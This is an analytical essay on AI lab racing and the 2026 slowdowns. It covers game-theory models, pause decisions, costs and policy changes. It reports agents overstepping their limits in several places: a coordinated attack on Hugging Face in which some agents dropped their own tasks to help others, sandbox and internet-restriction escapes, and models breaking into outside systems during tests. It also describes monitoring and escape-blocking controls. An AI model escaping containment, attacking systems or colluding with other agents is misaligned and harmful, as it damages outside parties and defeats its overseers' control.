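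OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and some people distrust its motives. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's first announcement was mainly public relations. An AI company can benefit from stories about how powerful its models are. But the attack was real, though OpenAI may have chosen its words to suit itself. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the outside investigators read the agents' messages themselves.

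In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects to another word, "rogue", which he argues makes software sound human and obscures more important issues. The word suggests an agent that has rejected its task, but most of these agents were trying too hard to complete theirs. Anthropic makes the same point about its four incidents. That description fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because some agents there stopped working on their own tasks and helped the group instead. Moody doesn't play down the danger, and his article links the incidents to researchers' calls for a slowdown.

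Others put most of the blame on the tests. The newsletter EHO Musings calls the Hugging Face attack a "clear system failure". OpenAI's engineers had combined impossible goals with no way to give up, a huge budget, powerful hacking tools and shared systems through which agents could communicate. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. For example, OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox, whereas OpenAI reports that a mistake had left the internet connected in another company's test of its models.

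The best evidence for this view is an experiment OpenAI ran after the attack. It repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions, and in some conditions the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Customers' agents are probably much safer than those in the incident reports.

Poor test design can't be the whole explanation, though. Weak isolation let the agents reach other people's systems, but it doesn't explain why they tried to. Mythos 5 misbehaved in some of AISI's runs even though it could have solved the challenge within the rules, and the escape on 20 September came after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

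A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when a lab runs very many agents. Suppose 5% of agents in a poorly protected test would attack the surrounding systems, and safeguards cut this to 0.05%. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to 10. That would be a great improvement if the agents were separate. If they could communicate, ten might still be enough to start a joint attack, since the message board behind the July attack began with one agent asking for help.

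## Competitive pressure in theory and in the market

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a lab that prefers caution may still race, because it expects that if it slowed down alone, rivals would take its customers and the danger would stay the same.

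### A game between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to race on agents or go slowly. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the other $4 billion. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both go slowly, 10% if one races and 15% if both do, and a disaster costs each lab the same amount, whichever lab causes it. The table shows A's expected result in billions of dollars, which is its earnings minus its expected loss from a disaster.

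| What the labs do | Disaster costs each lab $40 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 9.2 | 8 | 6 |
| A races, B goes slowly | 12 | 6 | −4 |
| A goes slowly, B races | 0 | −6 | −16 |
| Both race | 4 | −5 | −20 |

If a disaster costs each lab $40 billion, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and end up with 4 when they could have had 9.2.

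At $100 billion, A does best by matching B's pace. Racing past a slow rival would earn A another $6 billion but add $8 billion of expected damage. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two cautious labs can stay cautious without a contract, but labs that are already racing can get stuck doing so, even if both would prefer to slow down. At $200 billion, A should go slowly even if B races.

Verification is enough to solve the $100 billion game. A should go slowly if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will, so it only needs reasonable evidence of what B is doing. In the $40 billion game, A would race even if it were certain that B was going slowly, so the labs also need a penalty. If they accept a rule that fines a lab $5 billion when inspectors catch it racing, a 50% chance of detection makes the expected fine $2.5 billion, less than the $2.8 billion A gains by racing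 past a slow rival. A 90% chance raises the expected fine to $4.5 billion, and going slowly becomes A's best choice whatever B does.

These results depend on what a disaster costs the labs, not what it costs everyone else. If a disaster cost the public $1 trillion but each lab only $40 billion, both labs would still race. Making labs pay for more of the harm they cause could therefore slow them down even without an agreement.

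### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of a race between AI teams. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

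Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. However, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

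Armstrong and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to accept the risk of less safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

In the model, one team wins everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and teams choose their safety level once. AI labs in 2026 share a market, can cause an accident without being in the lead, and can adjust their safety levels in response to one another. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but its conclusion that more teams and more hostility usually make a race more dangerous is plausible.

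Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. They find, as in the table, that only racing is stable at low risk, either racing or pacing can be stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk.

Their equations also show how much risk firms might accept. Suppose the annual risk of disaster is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety research. Racing together is then worth more to both firms than pacing together if that risk is below

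(1 − g) × growth

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed, and growth is how fast profits rise when both firms race. If g is one half and profits grow by about 20% a year, the threshold is 10% a year. Firms that cared only about profit could therefore prefer a race with a 9% annual risk of disaster, because in the model all they lose is their future profits.

In this model, secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model can't react to each other. Since real labs can, Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide. It also suggests that an agreement covering only public releases would be weak, since labs use their models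 internally first.

### When restraint is worth its cost

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), written in a personal capacity, the Anthropic philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people too readily assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction. The risk is 60% if its rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is waiting, rushing cuts humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 50%, which is worthwhile only for a country that values a shared future less than about 56% as much as one it leads (0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56).

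This gives little comfort if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

Delay also does harm, since people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. Even if superintelligence would remove both risks, he calculates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects safety research to achieve reductions of that size each year for at least a few years. On this reasoning, the case for delay depends more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is, so a pause in which nobody learned anything would not be worthwhile even if the danger were great.

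Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a lab to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety until the lead runs out. Or it can drop out of the race, which leaves the other labs' risks in place. He is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country, where a neutral body can check each company's safety case without passing its secrets to competitors. Regulation between countries is much harder, because the United States would expect an international inspector to leak American methods to China.

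An international limit could start with computing power, which depends on a few chip suppliers and large, visible data centres. But better algorithms would gradually weaken it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The time a secret project would need to catch up with a paused leader is then

- with 10% of the leader's computing power, 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months
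- with 1%, 8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

He concludes that a pause of a few years may be feasible but one lasting decades probably isn't. His main worries about international restraint are that enforcing it would concentrate power and that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

His essay is about superintelligence, and slowing agents would be a smaller step. A lab that restricted an agent's permissions could quickly reverse the decision, so a mistake would do less harm. But outsiders would find such restrictions harder to verify, because permission settings don't show up in satellite images as data centres do.

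### What a slower lab could lose

Anthropic's revenue shows the commercial stakes. Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was more than 12 times the figure a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the company's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October. It also reports that the run rate rose by $10 billion in a single month and that 11,900 customers each paid more than $100,000 a year.

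If the run rate kept rising by $10 billion a month, delaying this growth by one month would cost $10 billion a year. The cost of slowing agents would probably be lower, because some customers would wait and the totals include everything Anthropic sells, not just agents. Anthropic also warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

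Anthropic faces pressure from its spending commitments as well as from rivals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the current run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic would therefore have to keep growing to pay its bills even if every competitor agreed to slow down.

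Leads are also short. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it third overall in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As a coding agent, it scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had been first on the same index. A lab that can lose first place in three weeks has little lead to give up by slowing down, at least among released models. Its unreleased models may be further ahead, and frequent releases don't prove the underlying research is moving faster.

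The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports fears among American labs and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. An American lab that paused alone for longer than that gap could expect Chinese models to overtake it.

### What lab employees asked for

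In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that AI research may soon be largely automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

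The statement's signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask for a pause now or name a date, limit or capability level at which one should begin. They also do not mention tool use or consumer agents. Someone could sign the statement and still want labs to release agents as fast as possible until the technology and rules exist.

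The statement's modest wording probably helped attract so many senior signatories, but it also makes the statement weak evidence of what they would give up. Altman says OpenAI helped shape the language. Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing will work only if it is international, and warns that doing it badly could make things worse.

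### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

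The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

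These commitments amount to giving up a lead and matching other labs' caution. They don't cover cases where Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. That omission is important because leads were so short in autumn 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

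In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote to the old promise let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the accompanying new public risk reports.

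According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely are less forgiving and think it broke its word. Whichever view is right, the episode shows that a voluntary promise is a poor form of verification, because a rival deciding whether to slow down has to consider that the promise may change just when it becomes hard to keep.

### China, incumbents and the courts

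US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejects a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

This is a good argument against a long American pause with no agreement, but a weaker one against the employees' request for tools that would let countries slow down together. Bessent also assumes that China would never show restraint, but Moonshot says it cut its model's hacking skills before releasing the weights. That is far short of a pause, but it suggests that a Chinese lab may accept some limits that also serve its own interests.

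Chinese critics have dismissed the American calls as a Cold War tactic. Their suspicion has some basis. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies would block its rivals' access to chips, gain military superiority through AI and then offer to share the benefits. In his 2026 plan, Amodei wants the United States to work with authoritarian governments too, though he acknowledges that cooperation with China will be difficult. Officials in Beijing may reasonably ask whether a slowdown would simply preserve America's lead.

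Some critics suspect the leading companies of protecting their own position. A rule that stopped every company from advancing would favour whoever was ahead, and a company with $81 billion in annualised revenue can meet expensive safety requirements more easily than a start-up can. But the leading companies have also made enormous spending commitments that depend on growth, so they have financial reasons both to support and to oppose such rules. Their lobbying is more informative than their presumed motives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says that technology companies often take one position in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

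Some industry leaders oppose coordination. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks competition will push companies to make their models safe, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports both views in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Competition probably discourages failures that customers notice, such as deleted files, but it does less to protect outsiders like Hugging Face. Anthropic's revenue kept climbing after the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems.

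Even labs that want to slow down together face a legal problem, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may violate competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

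The suit's claims are unproven, and similar public statements don't amount to an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the conversations that a stable slowdown might need. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that held every lab to the same standard would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves.

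### Whether someone else would build it anyway

The claim that someone else will build it is mostly true of an ordinary coding agent. If Anthropic withdrew its agent, customers could switch to a Google model that scores about as well and costs less, so the withdrawal would mostly change who sold the agents.

The claim is much weaker for accidents during a lab's own training and testing. If OpenAI had not run its badly isolated hacking test in July, no competitor would have run it instead. Suppose that five labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is

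1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one lab stops, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

But if the other four expand to serve its customers, and each one's risk rises to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. One lab's restraint therefore reduces the total risk only if its competitors don't increase theirs by as much. Competitors are less likely to offset the reduction when the lab tightens its internal tests than when it withdraws a popular product.

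Which lab leads could also matter, as Anthropic argues, if the cautious lab is safer than the ones that would replace it. Every lab has a reason to believe it is safer than the others, but they can't all be right. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-bounds actions in AISI's July test. That is a good reason not to take a lab's claim to be safer than its competitors on trust, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic is less careful than they are.

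Labs also copy one another's safety policies. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first scaling policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and trace parts of the California, New York and European Union rules to these frameworks. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. So far, however, labs have mostly copied policies that require only a small sacrifice compared with giving up a product, so there is less reason to expect them to copy a long pause.

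Competitors also copy capabilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an American official who says Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If distillation matters even moderately, an American lab that delays releasing its best agent also delays the Chinese labs that would have learned from it. That advantage shrinks if another American lab releases an equally good agent.

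## The slowdowns labs tried in 2026 and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for their competitors to agree. These slowdowns are rough natural experiments. People can compare what happened before and after them, but the labs chose the timing, changed several things at once and reported most of the results themselves.

### The model Anthropic held back

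In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* reports that from early April the company also moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic said hardening its defences took priority over research where necessary.

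The public waited about two months for a model similar to Mythos Preview. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and described its capabilities as similar to Mythos Preview's. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a rough idea of the ability customers went without. Anthropic added strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards to Fable 5 rather than making the model weaker before selling it, and made a version without those safeguards called Mythos 5.

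Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173*, a week into the halt, that the Trump administration wanted the company to fix a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. He thought this was impossible, because a model that can write secure code can also find the weaknesses in insecure code. A government can halt a product without the company's agreement, but the halt is hard to end if no developer can meet the condition for ending it.

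### The summer pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its training. MTS Live's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to some evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had delayed public releases before, holding back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and testing GPT-4 for seven months, but it had never paused training over safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

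The pause lasted two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If nobody resolves the alert in that time, the software pauses the work automatically. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, so the episode did not delay it for long.

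Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some work too, after its own models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the announcement, but some environments were to stay off until staff had reviewed them or updated their monitoring.

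Anthropic built a tool that watches a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, and ends the task. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames poor operational security as well as the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The company had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but those warning signs alone had not led it to pause.

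The pause came about six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who led that change wrote that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was promising to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. That the company then paused without having promised to counts against the view that a lab will never slow down unilaterally, though a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the old policy could have required.

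### OpenAI stops a second time

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, after one agent escaped its internet restrictions and others went beyond their instructions on government websites. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

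A condition like that is better for safety than a fixed number of days, because it ties the restart to the problem. But the company decides whether the condition has been met, and it loses money while it waits. No rival was under official pressure to join. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

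### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

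Amodei wrote in his essay that no incident prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as aiming to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". After the summer pauses, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher had asked for just such a slowdown, before something went wrong.

Some news reports conflated the training delay with two other measures described in the same essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, that misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use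 of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

The essay also introduced an experiment in which Anthropic, once it has a significantly more powerful model, will wait 14 days before using it to help build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

### What the labs slowed

Sorted by the four parts of a lab's work that it can slow separately, the measures look like this:

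| Slowdown | Agentic training | Tools and permissions | Internal deployment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | | | | Mythos Preview withheld |
| OpenAI, August | Some frontier training paused for two weeks | Tests better isolated | | |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier tasks paused for several weeks | Most outbound internet traffic blocked | | |
| OpenAI, September | Training of the most capable models paused | | | |
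| Anthropic, autumn | | | One model's use limited; 14-day wait before new models help build stronger ones | New frontier models held back |

Some measures don't fit these columns. OpenAI's pauses probably covered more than agentic training, and both companies also paused tests. Anthropic's six-week delay concerns pretraining, which comes before a model learns to work as an agent.

None of these measures moved problem solving back into the model's parameters, which the Hacker News post had recommended. The November delay was closer to the opposite, because pretraining stores most of a model's knowledge in its weights. Otherwise, the labs mainly tightened controls on the environments where agents train and work. They also kept selling more capable agents, such as Fable 5.2.

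This pattern suggests that lab leaders worry more about capability getting ahead of control than about tool use itself. They also have a commercial reason for this view, since agents are among their most valuable products.

### What it cost them

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's delays "costly" and that OpenAI describes its pause as carrying a competitive cost. Neither gives a figure, so any estimate has to come from what happened in the market.

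Google DeepMind kept releasing models and took first place on Artificial Analysis's index a month after OpenAI's second pause, but it soon lost the lead again. So pausing for a few weeks did not visibly stop either company from competing. The pauses may still have made the companies' autumn models worse, since nobody knows how good those models would have been otherwise.

If delaying all of Anthropic's recent growth by a month would cost it $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $14 billion. The November delay should cost much less, because the company will keep winning customers with its existing models.

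Investors don't seem to have expected a large loss. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price movement is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise counts against the idea that a lab's share price will automatically fall if it slows down. It could also mean that investors thought the delay was too small to matter.

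### What to do with the extra time

Amodei set out his case for slowing in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Models in 2026 do all of these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

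Two developments convinced Amodei that the time was also urgently needed. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Findings on this from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point in different directions. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right about the timing, such an attack would become possible between March and September 2027.

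His argument about 2023 works better for some kinds of safety research than for others. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, would have learned little from their reruns of the Mythos 5 incident if the model could not break into anything. But much of what the labs built during the pauses was ordinary security. A company does not need a powerful model to learn that it should block internet traffic by default, and could have done so years earlier.

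The September escape has already tested some of the results, as it came about a month after OpenAI announced better isolation and monitoring. The 30-minute alert may also be slow for agents, which would take nearly 150 actions in that time at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. That criticism applies more to OpenAI's alerts than to Anthropic's measures, because software that blocks an action before it happens is a preventative control, if it works.

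Anthropic has finished one safety project with a published goal and deadline. In February it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

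A result like that could justify a delay, because someone can compare it with the goal. But Anthropic itself judged the result, and it had set the goal before any of the training pauses. Also, the project concerns people who misuse a model, not agents that break their instructions.

A more direct test would compare how often agents misbehave before and after a pause. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, though still far too often. These models differ in many ways, so the pause may not explain the improvement.

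### How much delay six weeks buys

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has tried to estimate how much the November measures would slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction. But in his group's model, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during those weeks, so they recover most of the lost time when the run begins.

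The 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. The estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. Each figure is the middle of a wide range.

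A short wait has a larger effect because it comes round again with every new model. Suppose a lab's current model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would make it 2.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does as much as it would do with the new one in

14 × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 11.2 days

It therefore loses 2.8 days per model, or about 17 days in a year with six new models, whereas postponing a single training run delays the lab only once.

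Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he concludes it probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

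Domestic limits might provide most of the time needed to make AI safe if that takes a year or two, but they can't if it takes ten. Nobody has shown which estimate is closer to the truth, and the few weeks gained in 2026 are much too short to settle the question.

Small steps can still be worth taking. If the six-week postponement delays powerful AI by three days, it has to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.001 to 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile, by Carlsmith's estimate.

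### Racing while asking others to slow down

Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other in 2026. That is consistent with a race to the top, but a simpler explanation is that both had just had serious incidents.

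Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced by Anthropic's strategy of racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety. He points out that it encourages other companies to race on both capabilities and safety. That would be a reasonable trade-off if Anthropic's safety standards were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in first place, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying so hard to be first.

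He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances dictate its choices in ways outsiders can't easily see. Others have been more critical. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

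OpenAI proposes common rules so that no lab has to slow down alone. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, but OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should be.

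### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

The public learned about Anthropic's summer pause after most of the training had already resumed. A competitor that wanted to match the pause could not have known about it at the time, let alone confirmed it. Adler therefore wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

When Anthropic called in June for the option of a joint slowdown, Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) predicted that labs would be unlikely to accept a verification institution that required them to share data and possibly give up competitive advantages. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company, which suggests that the prediction was too pessimistic about at least one lab. Their presence makes Anthropic's next pause easier to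 confirm, but it doesn't help Anthropic find out what its rivals are doing.

Critics also suspect that a pause may suit a company for other reasons. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause with his staff in September, just as OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Demand for Astra was using up the company's computing power. A company that is short of chips may be able to move them from training to serving customers during a pause, so it gives up less by pausing, and it gains if its rivals stop too.

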